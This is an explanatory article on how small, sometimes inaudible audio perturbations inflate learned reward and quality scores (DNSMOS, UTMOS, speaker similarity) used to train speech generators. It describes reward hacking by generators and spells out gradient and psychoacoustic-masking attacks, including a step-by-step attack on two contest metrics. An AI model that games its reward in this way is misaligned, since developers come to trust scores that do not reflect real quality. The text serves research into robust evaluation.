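# How small changes to audio fool learned reward models in speech generation

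## Why speech systems are trained against a learned score

A speech generator is a computer program that produces speech audio, for example by reading a text aloud (text-to-speech) or recovering a clear voice from a noisy recording (speech enhancement). Developers increasingly train generators to raise a score that a second neural network, called a reward model, computes from the audio. Some reward models estimate how good a recording would sound to human listeners, while others recognise the words, the speaker or the emotion. All of them make mistakes. Certain small changes to the audio, some of them inaudible, can raise the score sharply without improving the audio for a listener. A generator can learn to make these changes because training favours a higher score whatever its cause.

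Reward models exist because the alternative, asking people, is slow and expensive.

### Asking listeners

The usual measure of how good speech sounds is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the MOS is the average of their ratings. The method comes from telephone engineering. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996) covers the laboratory test. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* covers the online version, in which people listen in their own surroundings and on their own devices.

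Speech researchers treat the listening test as the gold standard, but a single recording's MOS is imprecise. *DNSMOS*, a 2020 Microsoft paper by Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, compared separate runs of an online listening test on the same clips. The ratings from different runs had a correlation of only about 0.5 for individual clips, but above 0.9 when averaged over many clips from the same system. A test with enough clips can therefore rank systems well even when its ratings of individual recordings are unreliable.

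Listening tests need many clips and many listeners, and it is hard to get enough of either. In *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that the cost becomes prohibitive as the number of systems to compare grows. In *Position*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer problem, which they call a ceiling effect. Synthetic speech has become so good that scores cluster near the top of the scale, and the test no longer separates the best systems from one another.

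### Replacing the listeners

Engineers tried to replace listeners with automatic measures long before neural networks could do this well. The best-known attempt is PESQ, which the ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) defines for narrow-band telephone calls. PESQ is a fixed, hand-written procedure that compares a degraded signal with the clean original and estimates listeners' ratings from the differences. It can't be used on a recording made in a real street, because no clean original exists. It also suits text-to-speech poorly, since there are many good ways to say a sentence and no single correct waveform to compare with.

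Researchers still use PESQ, although the ITU withdrew it in January 2024 in favour of a successor, P.863. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) chose PESQ to check a neural network because another network might have similar weaknesses.

To build a quality predictor, developers collect recordings that listeners have rated and train a network to predict the rating from the audio alone, without a clean reference. Four of these networks appear often in speech research.

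DNSMOS takes the spectrogram of a nine-second clip, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment, and outputs one score. Reddy and colleagues trained it on about 120,000 rated clips from more than 200 noise suppressors. In *DNSMOS P.835*, Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021) introduced a later version that outputs three scores: one for the speech, one for the background noise and one overall. They trained it on about 30,000 clips, or 75 hours.

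NISQA (Mittag, Naderi and colleagues, 2021) also takes a spectrogram as input. Its 59 training datasets contain 72,903 files and focus on faults in telephone and internet calls, such as lost packets and clipping. The model outputs an overall MOS and separate scores for noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness.

SSL-MOS takes a raw waveform and outputs a single MOS. Cooper and colleagues started from wav2vec 2.0, a network that had learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. They added one linear layer and trained the result on BVCC, a collection of 7,106 clips from 187 speech systems, with eight ratings per clip.

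UTMOS (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022) likewise takes the waveform as input, builds on wav2vec 2.0, is trained on BVCC and outputs a single MOS. It scores each short frame of audio and averages the scores. The original contest entry combined many models, but the UTMOS in common use is a single network from that set, as *SAMOS* (2024) notes.

These predictors do well on audio similar to their training data. In a comparison of entries to a noise-suppression contest, DNSMOS had a correlation of 0.93 with listeners' average rating of each system, against 0.78 for PESQ. Averaging over whole systems makes predictors look somewhat more accurate than they are on single clips. For the later version of DNSMOS, the overall score's correlation with listeners' ratings is 0.98 across systems but 0.82 across clips. The lower figure is more relevant to training because rewards are usually given for single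 clips.

Learned predictors are less accurate on unfamiliar material. One of Cooper and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 predictors had a clip-level correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.87 on BVCC, but 0.55 on Chinese speech from another listening test, without further training. Yang and colleagues object in particular to the practice of scoring synthetic speech with DNSMOS, which was trained on the output of noise suppressors.

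### Two kinds of generator

A modern text-to-speech system is often a chain of networks. CosyVoice 3, which Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CosyVoice 3*, built at Alibaba, is a good example:

1. A language model reads the text and produces speech tokens, 25 for each second of speech. A speech token is a discrete code that carries what the voice says and something of how it says it.
2. A flow-matching model turns the tokens, together with a short sample of the voice to copy, into a spectrogram.
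3. A vocoder, a network for this one purpose, turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

In training, the flow-matching model in the middle step receives mixtures *x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)·*x*₀ + *t*·*x*₁, where *x*₀ is random noise, *x*₁ is the spectrogram of real speech and *t* runs from 0 to 1. It learns to predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the speech. To generate a spectrogram, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions for a few steps, ten or sixteen in recent work. Some systems don't use tokens. F5-TTS, for instance, goes from text to spectrogram with flow matching alone.

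Speech enhancement aims to turn a noisy recording into the same utterance without the noise, but a suppressor can remove some of the voice as well. In the contest that supplied ratings for the later DNSMOS metric, one entry raised listeners' rating of the background by 1.73 points and lowered their rating of the speech by 0.62, yet the overall rating rose by 0.39. Predicted quality has influenced the design of these systems for some time. *Multi-CMGAN+/+* (2023) describes an enhancement system built around predicting several quality metrics, including DNSMOS.

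### Training to raise a score

Both kinds of generator first learn by imitating large collections of recorded speech. This trains them to produce plausible speech, which is not quite the same as speech that people prefer, so developers often add a second stage. In this stage, the generator produces audio, a reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the generator to make high-scoring output more likely, using either the reward model's gradients or a comparison of scores across several samples.

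In symbols, training seeks the generator that maximises

*E*[*R*(*x*)] − *β*·*D*

where *R*(*x*) is the score of an output *x*, *E* is the average over outputs, and *D* measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage. The constant *β* sets the price of moving away. Without the second term, nothing in the formula would hold the generator near ordinary speech except the score itself.

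Human listeners could not supply *R* fast enough for training. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) generated 512 clips in each round of training for CosyVoice 3. At five ratings per clip, one round would need 2,560 human ratings, and the roughly 57,000 ratings in the entire BVCC listening test would cover only about 22 rounds. A quality predictor can score the clips without listeners.

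Developers commonly use other rewards besides predicted quality. To reward intelligibility, they run a speech recogniser on the generated audio and compare its transcript with the intended text. The reward can be 1 minus the word error rate, which is the number of word errors divided by the number of words in the intended text. For voice cloning, they reward speaker similarity. A network trained to tell speakers apart converts the generated clip and a sample of the target voice into two vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. For expressive speech, the reward is an emotion recogniser's estimate of the probability that the clip conveys the requested emotion. All of these scores depend on a neural network, including the word error rate, so all of them are learned rewards.

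None of the four is the same as good speech. Yang and colleagues argue that once word error rate is low enough, or speaker similarity high enough, further gains make little difference to a listener. A training procedure does not automatically stop optimizing them at that point.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

Du and colleagues train CosyVoice 3's language model with differentiable reward optimisation. The main reward is the probability that a speech recogniser assigns to the correct text. Further rewards can come from emotion recognition, MOS prediction and audio event detection. All of these reward networks work on speech tokens rather than the finished audio, because running the flow-matching model and the vocoder at every step would take too much computation.

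In Wang and colleagues' comparison, this training cut the smaller CosyVoice 3 model's character error rate on a Chinese test from 1.16 to 0.75 per cent. Speaker similarity, which the reward does not cover, fell from 0.780 to 0.774 in Chinese and from 0.718 to 0.695 in English.

FlowTTS-GRPO, also from Alibaba, applies rewards to the flow-matching model and does compute them from finished audio. Wang and colleagues combine three rewards: speaker similarity, recognition accuracy and the overall score of the later DNSMOS. They divide each reward by its spread, so that one that varies widely does not dominate, and then add them with weights of 1, 1 and 0.4. When the DNSMOS weight was 0.2, the DNSMOS score stayed near its starting point. Raising the weight to 1.0 made that score rise faster, but speaker similarity grew more slowly. Wang and colleagues also report that training on a single reward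 often leads to reward hacking, in which the generator raises that score at the expense of other qualities.

Training with all three rewards raised CosyVoice 3's DNSMOS score on the Chinese test from 3.35 to 3.54 and its speaker similarity from 0.83 to 0.86. Similarity also improved when measured by a second network that was not used in training. Wang and colleagues then had ten native speakers of each language compare 30 samples from the systems before and after training, and the listeners consistently preferred the trained versions. The test is small, and its results don't separate the effect of DNSMOS from that of the other two rewards. Still, the scores and the listeners' judgments improved together, so training on a learned score does not always fail. The same research group has used the technique for speech enhancement, in a system named FlowSE-GRPO.

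Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue in *GSRM* that a predictor that reduces speech to a single number can give unreliable rewards, and their results support this for naturalness in conversation. When they split the human raters of each clip into two random groups, the groups' averages correlated at 0.53. The ratings from a large speech model they trained to output ratings directly correlated with the human ratings at only 0.22.

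Their alternative first writes out evidence about the pitch, loudness and timing of the vowels, then reasons from it to a rating. It was trained on 31,000 expert ratings and agrees with human raters almost as closely as they agree with each other. Shen and colleagues then used it as the reward for a conversational speech model and report more natural speech. The reasoning makes a rating easier to inspect, but the speech model is still trained against a score from a neural network.

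Huang and Toda trace how researchers first used quality predictors to evaluate finished systems, and more recently as training losses and rewards. When a predictor only evaluates finished speech, its errors may favour one system or another more or less by accident. In training, an error that gives a clip too high a score makes similar clips more likely in the next round, so the generator can drift towards sounds that the predictor overrates, and the score can rise without the speech improving. Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a network go wrong, gives good reason to expect that such sounds exist.

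## Inaudible, irrelevant and harmful changes to speech

*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on emotional text-to-speech, gives two descriptions of the changes that fool reward models, and they seem to conflict. It states that a generator can earn undeserved rewards through "small, perceptually meaningless modifications". It also reports that a generator learned to add mouth clicks and harsh plosives (consonants such as *p* and *t*), which made its speech sound less natural. It is hard to see how a change that means nothing to listeners could make speech sound worse.

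The word "meaningless" can describe three kinds of changes to speech. A change is inaudible if listeners cannot tell the altered recording from the original better than chance. It is irrelevant if listeners can hear it but it has no bearing on what the reward model should measure. It is harmful if listeners can hear it and think the speech is worse because of it.

A change to speech is perceptually meaningless if, as listeners judge it, it adds nothing of what the reward model should measure. Such a change can still be audible or harmful. A click, for example, doesn't make a voice angrier or happier, so it is irrelevant to an emotion score, but it spoils the recording. A faint hiss may lower the sound quality but leave every word clear, which makes it irrelevant to a reward for intelligibility.

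### Listeners' ratings and predicted scores

Huang and Toda write *f*(*x*) for the rating that listeners would give a recording *x*, and *g*(*x*) for the score that a quality predictor gives it. The notation also works for other rewards, if *f* stands for listeners' judgement of whatever *g* should measure. With a perfect predictor, any change to the recording would move *f* and *g* together. With a real one, they can come apart in four ways:

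| Predicted score *g* | Listeners' rating *f* | Effect of training to raise *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Unchanged | Encourages the change |
| Rises | Falls | Encourages the change |
| Unchanged | Falls | Neither encourages nor discourages it |
| Falls | Unchanged | Discourages the change |

The first two rows are both forms of reward inflation, and training encourages them because it depends only on *g*. An inaudible change can raise *g* but cannot change *f*, because listeners who cannot tell two recordings apart have no basis for preferring one.

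Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, produced a clear case in which *g* rose and *f* did not. They took the output of seven speech enhancement systems from a 2026 contest and added a small signal to each clip. They used gradient descent to choose a signal that would raise the average score from four predictors (DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and the newer SCOREQ), with a penalty for moving away from the original clip. For one system, the average NISQA score rose from 3.11 to 4.42 and the DNSMOS score from 2.96 to 3.45. Eleven listeners then rated versions of ten clips side by side on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they rated that system's altered clips 0.22 points lower than the originals.

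A difference that small could easily be chance, but that doesn't prove the alteration had no effect, so Ochiai and colleagues calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. The alteration changed that system's average rating by at most 1.8 points in either direction, whereas the same listeners rated two of the contest's systems 8.5 points apart. The test was small, and it doesn't show that the alteration was inaudible, because listeners rated quality and may have heard a difference they didn't mind.

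In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) give an example of a score that rises while quality falls. They trained a small speech enhancement network to raise the SSL-MOS score of its output, which went up by 0.26 points while PESQ went down by 0.23. They ran no listening test, so PESQ has to stand in for *f*, and the size of its fall varied a good deal across three training runs. Two other measures that compare the output with the clean original, one of intelligibility and one of distortion, got worse more consistently.

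Huang and Toda tried to produce the other two combinations in UTMOS. They searched for recordings that sound worse but keep their score, and for recordings that sound the same but score lower. Alavi and Williamson point out that training rewards a generator for raising the score, not for maintaining it. Still, a predictor that does not penalize damage is a risky reward, because it will not discourage damage that comes from another part of training. A fall in *g* with no change in *f* matters more in evaluation, where it can lower a good system's ranking.

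### Testing whether a change is audible

The simplest way to find out whether people can hear a change is a same-different test. Listeners hear two clips and say whether they are the same or different. Some pairs contain the original and the altered version, and others repeat the same clip. *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* notes that participants find this kind of task easy to understand, but that their true sensitivity is hard to recover from their answers, because the answers also depend on how they decide what counts as different.

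Many people answer "same" when they are unsure. In *Near-Merger and Contextual Sensitivity in the Perception of /n-l/ in Sichuan Mandarin*, listeners compared syllables that began with sounds between *n* and *l*. With one vowel, they answered "different" for 37 per cent of the pairs that differed and 22 per cent of the identical pairs. This gap shows that they could hear some difference, though the 37 per cent alone would suggest that they mostly missed it.

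Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called *d*′ (d-prime). The rate for identical pairs shows how large a difference must seem before listeners report it, and, given that, the rate for differing pairs shows how large the real difference seemed to them. A *d*′ of zero means listeners could not tell differing pairs from identical ones. For the two vowels in this experiment, it was 1.03 and 0.45.

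The share of correct answers can be misleading for the same reason. If half the pairs are identical, a listener who always answers "same" will get half right, as they would by guessing. If most pairs differ, that listener will score below half, even with good hearing. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (Lin, Tseng and Tsao, 2022) tested whether people could hear its perturbations against DNSMOS, and 21 of the 30 pairs differed.

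An ABX test avoids the problem. The listener hears the original, the altered version and then a third clip, X, which is a copy of one of them. The listener must say which one X matches and cannot answer "same", so someone who hears no difference has to guess and will be right about half the time. In 30 trials, guessing produces 20 or more correct answers only about 5 per cent of the time, so a score of 20 is fairly good evidence that the change is audible. A lower score is much weaker evidence that it is inaudible, because a listener who can pick the right clip 60 per cent of the time would reach 20 in only about three tests out of ten.

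### Why a small number can be a loud sound

Listening tests are too slow to run at every step of an optimisation, so researchers usually limit the size of the perturbation instead. A common measure is its level in decibels relative to the peak of the original signal:

level = 20 · log₁₀( max|*δ*| / max|*x*| )

Here *x* is the original waveform, *δ* is the perturbation, and max|·| is the largest absolute value each reaches. If the signal peaks at 1 and the perturbation at 0.03, the ratio is 0.03. Its logarithm is −1.52, and multiplying by 20 gives about −30 dB. Each further drop of 20 dB makes the perturbation's peak ten times smaller.

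In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this measure for changes that made a speech recogniser transcribe recordings as any sentence they chose. The changes averaged −31 dB, which they compared to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They accepted that the measure might be imperfect, but expected small enough changes to be imperceptible.

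However, the formula compares only two peaks, which can occur at different moments. Speech is loud in its vowels and nearly silent in its pauses. A perturbation that reaches 0.03 throughout a recording is about 30 dB below the voice during a vowel that peaks near 1. During a pause in which the original waveform reaches only 0.001, the same perturbation is about 30 dB above the original audio, and a listener will probably hear it as hiss.

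Changes with a small amplitude can make speech sound much worse. When Huang and Toda added random noise with an amplitude of 0.01 to clean speech, as a baseline for their attacks, listeners' average rating fell from 4.46 to 2.01.

Perturbations of the same size can also sound quite different. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people consistently rated speech with white noise lower than speech with adversarial perturbations of equal energy. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers how similar altered music clips sounded to the originals. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original with that of the perturbation. Some alterations were shifts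 in pitch or speed, which change nearly every number in the waveform, so the correlation might be higher for added noise alone.

### Hiding a perturbation under the speech

Much of the difference comes from auditory masking, in which one sound makes another harder to hear. A strong tone at 1,000 Hz tends to hide a weaker tone at 1,100 Hz, but has much less effect on one far away in frequency. A loud sound can also hide quieter ones for about a tenth of a second after it stops. MP3 compression relies on masking to store some parts of a recording less precisely without an obvious loss of quality. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used a similar model of hearing to make attacks on speech recognisers less noticeable.

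Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) extended this approach in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They cut each recording into short overlapping windows and found the strong peaks in each window's spectrum, which can mask other sounds. For each peak, they estimated how loud another sound could be at nearby frequencies before a listener would notice it. They combined these estimates with the quietest level people can hear in silence to get a masking threshold *θ*(*k*) for every frequency band *k*.

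Their attack then looked for a perturbation that minimised

*L* + *α* · average over *k* of max( *p*(*k*) − *θ*(*k*), 0 )

where *L* is low when the recogniser outputs the attacker's sentence, and *p*(*k*) is the perturbation's level in band *k*. The second term is zero in every band where the perturbation stays below the threshold, so sound in those bands adds no penalty, however large it is as a number. The constant *α* sets the weight of staying hidden. Qin and colleagues increased it whenever the attack was working and reduced it whenever the attack failed. They began with a perturbation whose peak they had limited in the usual way, because a large one proved too hard to push under the threshold, and then removed the limit.

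The attack worked on all 1,000 recordings they tried. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), it allowed peaks of up to 400 on a scale where the largest possible value is about 32,768, while Carlini and Wagner's attack allowed 100. A limit four times as high is a difference of 12 dB, yet listeners found the masked perturbations much harder to hear. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of three tests:

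| Question | Unaltered speech | Masking-based attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: does it contain any noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Original and altered clip: which is more natural? (chose the original) | 50% expected from guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Two clips: are they identical? (answered yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Whether the masking-based attack is inaudible depends on the test. When people heard one of its clips alone, they reported noise about as often as they did for clean speech. When they could compare it with the original, they picked out the original 66 per cent of the time, which is better than guessing. By the stricter standard of a comparison test, the change was faint but audible, despite the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title. Such tests need identical pairs because people sometimes hear differences that aren't there. In the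 last row, they judged identical clips to be the same only 85 per cent of the time.

### A fooled reward and an incomplete one

Speech can also get worse in training when the reward model makes no mistake. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean text-to-speech system to produce speech that a recogniser could transcribe accurately. The reward covered the words but not the prosody (pitch movement, rhythm and phrasing).

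Training cut the character error rate from 2.90 to 2.20 per cent, the lowest of any system compared. It also narrowed the voice's pitch range until the speech was almost monotone. Shin and colleagues had 27 people listen to pairs of clips from nine systems and choose the clip with the more natural pitch and flow, then converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings. The system's rating fell from 1,150 to 754, the lowest of the nine. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means listeners would prefer the earlier version about nine times out of ten.

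These results don't suggest that the generator had fooled the recogniser. The words probably became clearer, although a recogniser rather than a human transcriber counted the errors. If *f* is listeners' judgement of whether the words are right, *f* and *g* seem to have improved together. Listeners judged the speech less natural, but *g* did not measure naturalness.

A reward is fooled when its score rises but the quality it should measure does not. It is incomplete when both rise but some other quality suffers. A reward can be fooled and incomplete at once. For example, the clicks in emotional speech raised the emotion score without expressing any emotion, and the reward had no naturalness term to penalize them.

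A fooled reward needs a more reliable network, while an incomplete one needs an additional signal for the quality it leaves out. Not every added signal works. When Shin and colleagues added a reward for speaker similarity, the character error rate rose to 43 per cent, and the generator often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

They had more success with direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. They collected 200 pairs of clips in which people preferred one clip to the other, and trained the generator to make the preferred clip more likely. After two rounds of this training, starting from the original system and using new pairs each time, the error rate was 3.60 per cent and the Elo rating was 1,190. With so few votes, that rating is too close to the original 1,150 to establish an improvement, but it is far above the 754 that came from rewarding transcription alone.

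## How a small change can raise a score sharply

A waveform is a long list of numbers called samples. At 16 kHz, a common sampling rate in speech research, one second of audio contains 16,000 of them. Slightly changing any one sample barely affects a reward model's score. But someone who knows how the score responds to each sample can slightly change all of them at once, each in the direction that raises the score, and the small effects can add up to a large increase.

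### Adding up tiny effects

Let *R*(*x*) be the score of a waveform *x* with *n* samples. For each sample *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the slope of the score, meaning the points it would gain per unit of change in that sample. The *n* slopes together make up the gradient, which software can calculate in one backward pass through the network. For a small enough perturbation *δ*,

*R*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *R*(*x*) + *s*₁*δ*₁ + *s*₂*δ*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*δ*ₙ

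Suppose no sample may change by more than *ε*. The sum is then largest when *δ*ᵢ is +*ε* wherever the slope is positive and −*ε* wherever it is negative. Every product becomes *ε*·|*s*ᵢ|, so nothing cancels:

largest gain = *ε* · ( |*s*₁| + |*s*₂| + … + |*s*ₙ| )

Researchers first made this argument about image classifiers, but it holds for any network with a gradient.

An example with invented numbers shows the scale of the effect. A four-second recording at 16 kHz has 64,000 samples. Let *ε* be 0.002, where 1 is the largest value a sample can take, and let the slopes average 0.01 in absolute value. Changing one sample then adds about 0.00002 points to the score. Changing all 64,000 adds 0.002 × 0.01 × 64,000 = 1.28 points, which would raise a mediocre 3.0 to 4.28. If the speech peaks at 1, the perturbation is about 54 dB below that peak.

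If each change keeps its size but has a random sign, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If the slopes are all of similar size, the net effect is typically about 0.00002 × √64,000, or 0.005 points. Choosing every sign to raise the score makes the effect about 250 times larger, with the same amplitude at every sample.

A predicted score can change while listeners' ratings stay the same because the perturbation follows the gradient of the network's score with respect to the audio samples. Unless listeners' judgement happens to depend on the samples in the same way, the perturbation sounds to them much like faint random noise.

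The score can still rise when some of the signs are wrong. If a fraction *q* of them match the slopes, and the slopes are of similar size, the gain is 2*q* − 1 times the maximum. With 60 per cent of the signs right, the gain in the example is a fifth of 1.28, or about 0.26 points, so an approximate gradient can be good enough. Ochiai and colleagues, who raised four predictors' scores at once, had to replace some of the predictors' operations with versions that software could differentiate, and the replacements were not always exact. The final scores rose even though the functions they optimised differed slightly from the ones that produced those scores.

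How far a small change can move the score depends on the sum of the slopes, and a large number of samples is only one way for that sum to be large. Longer recordings have more samples, but they aren't always easier to attack. The slopes usually shrink as the recording gets longer, rather than staying at 0.01 as in the example. UTMOS, for instance, averages over frames, so each sample has a smaller share in the result of a longer recording, and the sum of the slopes may hardly grow. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard image networks before training, the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It also reports that the average size of the gradient closely tracks how vulnerable a network is.

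### Where the linear picture fails

The formula treats the slopes as constant, but they change as the waveform changes. It also doesn't limit scores to the rating scale, so for a clip that starts at 4.5, the worked example would predict a score of 5.78 out of 5.

The slopes at the clean recording predict the score poorly for random noise with an amplitude of 0.01. If the score were linear, reversing the sign of a perturbation would reverse its effect, so random noise would raise the score as often as it lowered it. But the noise that Huang and Toda used as a baseline, which had this amplitude, lowered the average UTMOS score from 4.30 to 2.51. Listeners also rated the noisy speech lower, so the lower score was correct.

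Huang and Toda also saw small changes raise a score sharply during an attack. They searched for waveforms that sounded bad but scored high, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable. On its first step, Adam moves every variable by roughly the learning rate, which they had set at 0.01. That step filled the recording with strong white noise, and the score collapsed. Over the next steps, Adam made small adjustments to the noise until the score was high again, although the recording still sounded bad.

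An attack therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. The linear formula describes a single small step fairly well, but an attacker cannot use the starting slopes to predict how far the score will eventually go. The recovery in Huang and Toda's experiment suggests that high scores also exist in places the first gradient does not point to.

### An early attack on DNSMOS

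In 2022, Lin and colleagues used this method on the three scores of the later DNSMOS. They did not simply push the scores up. For each clip they chose a target *y* far from the network's original output: any of the three scores that was 3 or lower got a target of 5, and any that was higher got a target of 1. They then looked for a perturbation that minimised

‖*F*(*x* + *δ*) − *F*(*x*)‖₁ + 10 · ‖*R*(*x* + *δ*) − *y*‖₁

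Here *F* converts a waveform into a spectrogram, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term is the total difference between the two spectrograms, so it favours perturbations that change the sound only slightly. The second term is the distance between the three scores and their targets, and the factor of 10 gives it more weight.

Lin and colleagues also needed to keep the perturbation small. They could have cut off any sample that went over the limit after each step, but instead they wrote the perturbation as

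*δ*ᵢ = 0.03 · tanh(*z*ᵢ)

and optimised *z*. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The optimiser can therefore move *z* freely, and the perturbation never reaches 0.03. Because they had normalised the recordings, this kept its level below −30 dB.

In one example, the network rated a clip from a noise-suppression dataset as good, with scores of 4.06 for speech, 4.16 for background and 3.73 overall. Adding a perturbation at −36 dB, whose peak was about 1.6 per cent of the speech's peak, lowered the scores to 0.99, 1.0 and 1.0, about as low as the scale allows.

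An attack that raises scores is more useful evidence about rewards than this example, which lowers one, because training pushes a generator toward higher scores. To first order, reversing the sign of every change to the audio turns the loss into an equal gain. However, this linear approximation is unreliable over a distance of three points, and there are many more ways to lower a predictor's score for a recording than to raise it.

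### Could people hear it?

Lin and colleagues gave their same-different test to 35 people, who could replay the clips as often as they liked. Of the 30 pairs, 21 contained an altered clip and nine contained two identical clips.

No pair received more than ten "different" answers, and one of the two pairs that received ten was an identical pair. Each participant gave between 8 and 17 correct answers. Lin and colleagues compared these totals with the 15 that a person would average by tossing a coin, and concluded that the participants were probably guessing and that the perturbations were likely imperceptible. Even 17 is not unusually high, since a coin-tosser would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

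The comparison with a coin is the weak point, because a listener who hears no difference may answer "identical" every time, which here gives 9 correct answers. More generally, a listener who cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart and answers "different" *k* times will average 9 + 0.4*k* correct answers, which is between 9 and 21.

The participants clearly weren't guessing at random. The counts for the pairs imply that, on average, they answered "different" to fewer than eight of the 30. If all 35 had picked either answer with equal probability, about six should have scored 18 or more. None did, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand such tests.

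When people lean towards answering "identical", the number of correct answers is a poor measure of their hearing. Someone who heard no difference and answered "different" 20 times could score 17, but so could someone who answered "different" only eight times and was right every time. Luck alone would produce those eight correct answers about 3.5 per cent of the time. They would therefore be some evidence of real ability in a single listener, but one such result is to be expected among 35 people.

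A *d*′ would be more informative, but Lin and colleagues report the totals for all 30 pairs together. For each pair, at least 25 of the 35 participants judged the clips to be identical, which shows that the changes were not obvious but not that they were inaudible. Ochiai and colleagues nevertheless later wrote that the test confirmed that listeners could not tell the clips apart.

### Retraining the predictor

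Lin and colleagues then tried to repair the network by adversarial training, which means training it on examples that fool it. They created a perturbation for every clip in a dataset of noisy speech with 11,572 training clips and 824 test clips. They then trained a new network, starting from the weights of the original DNSMOS, on both the unaltered and the altered training clips. The target score for both versions of a clip was the original network's score for the unaltered version. Training on the altered clips taught the new network to ignore the perturbations, while including the unaltered clips kept its scores for normal input close to the original network's.

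On the test clips, the perturbations changed the new network's scores less than half as much as the old network's. The new network's scores for unaltered clips stayed close to the original scores.

The new network had not seen the test perturbations before, but Lin and colleagues had calculated these perturbations from the old network's gradient. Because the new network has a different gradient, they may affect it less, even if it is just as easy to fool with perturbations calculated from its own gradient. Lin and colleagues do not report that test, which matters for training because a generator always learns from the current reward model.

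Another limit of the repair is that the new network also learned the old one's ordinary mistakes, because it was trained to match the old network's scores rather than listeners' ratings. Lin and colleagues chose this method because many speech collections have no ratings, but they note that real ratings would be better where they exist.

### The attack on two rewards at once

A stronger demonstration came in July 2026 from a contest in target speaker extraction. In this task, a system receives a recording of several people talking, together with a sample of one person's voice, and must recover only that person's speech. The REAL-TSE Challenge (2026) originally ranked entries on four automatic measures:

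- the token error rate, which is the word error rate for English and the character error rate for Mandarin
- F1, which is high if the output contains speech when, and only when, the target person is talking
- speaker similarity
- the overall score of the later DNSMOS

Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, describe an entry from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) and then an attack on two of these measures. The attack treats each output of their system separately:

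1. Create a list of variables, one for each sample, all starting at zero.
2. Apply tanh to each variable, multiply by 0.01 and add the results to the waveform. No sample can then change by more than 0.01.
3. Add up three losses: the mean squared difference between the spectrograms before and after, the square of 5 minus the DNSMOS score, and 1 minus the speaker similarity.
4. Calculate the gradient of the total and let Adam update the variables.
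5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 200 updates.

The printed pseudocode feeds the unaltered audio to DNSMOS and the speaker network, so the optimiser would get no gradient from either network. This is apparently a mistake, since the text describes gradients passing back through both networks to the perturbation. Klement and colleagues weighted the losses equally and say they didn't need to tune the weights, the learning rate or the number of steps.

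The attacks targeted the two measures separately and together. Speaker similarity uses one network for English and another for Mandarin, so one attack targeted only the English network.

| Attacked networks | DNSMOS overall | Speaker similarity | DNSMOS P.808 | Token error rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 0.52 | 3.33 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| DNSMOS | 4.18 | 0.52 | 3.33 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
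| English speaker network | 2.80 | 0.82 | 3.33 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| DNSMOS and English speaker network | 4.11 | 0.82 | 3.33 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| DNSMOS and both speaker networks | 4.07 | 0.99 | 3.33 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The attack raised DNSMOS by 1.35 points. When it also targeted both speaker networks, DNSMOS still rose by 1.24 points, and similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.99, where the maximum is 1. One perturbation could therefore raise several networks' scores with little loss, even though each sample can take only one value, and changing it raises one score and lowers the other wherever two networks' slopes have opposite signs.

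The perturbation may have been much smaller than its cap. Adam usually moves a variable by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At the printed rate of 0.001, 200 steps would take a variable to about 0.2, and 0.01 × tanh(0.2) is about 0.002, the same limit as in the worked example. *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge*, by the contest's organisers (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), gives an average length of about 17 seconds for the development recordings, or some 276,000 samples. By the linear formula, a gain of 1.35 points would then need slopes averaging about 0.0024. That is a quarter of the figure in the worked example, so the example's numbers are plausible.

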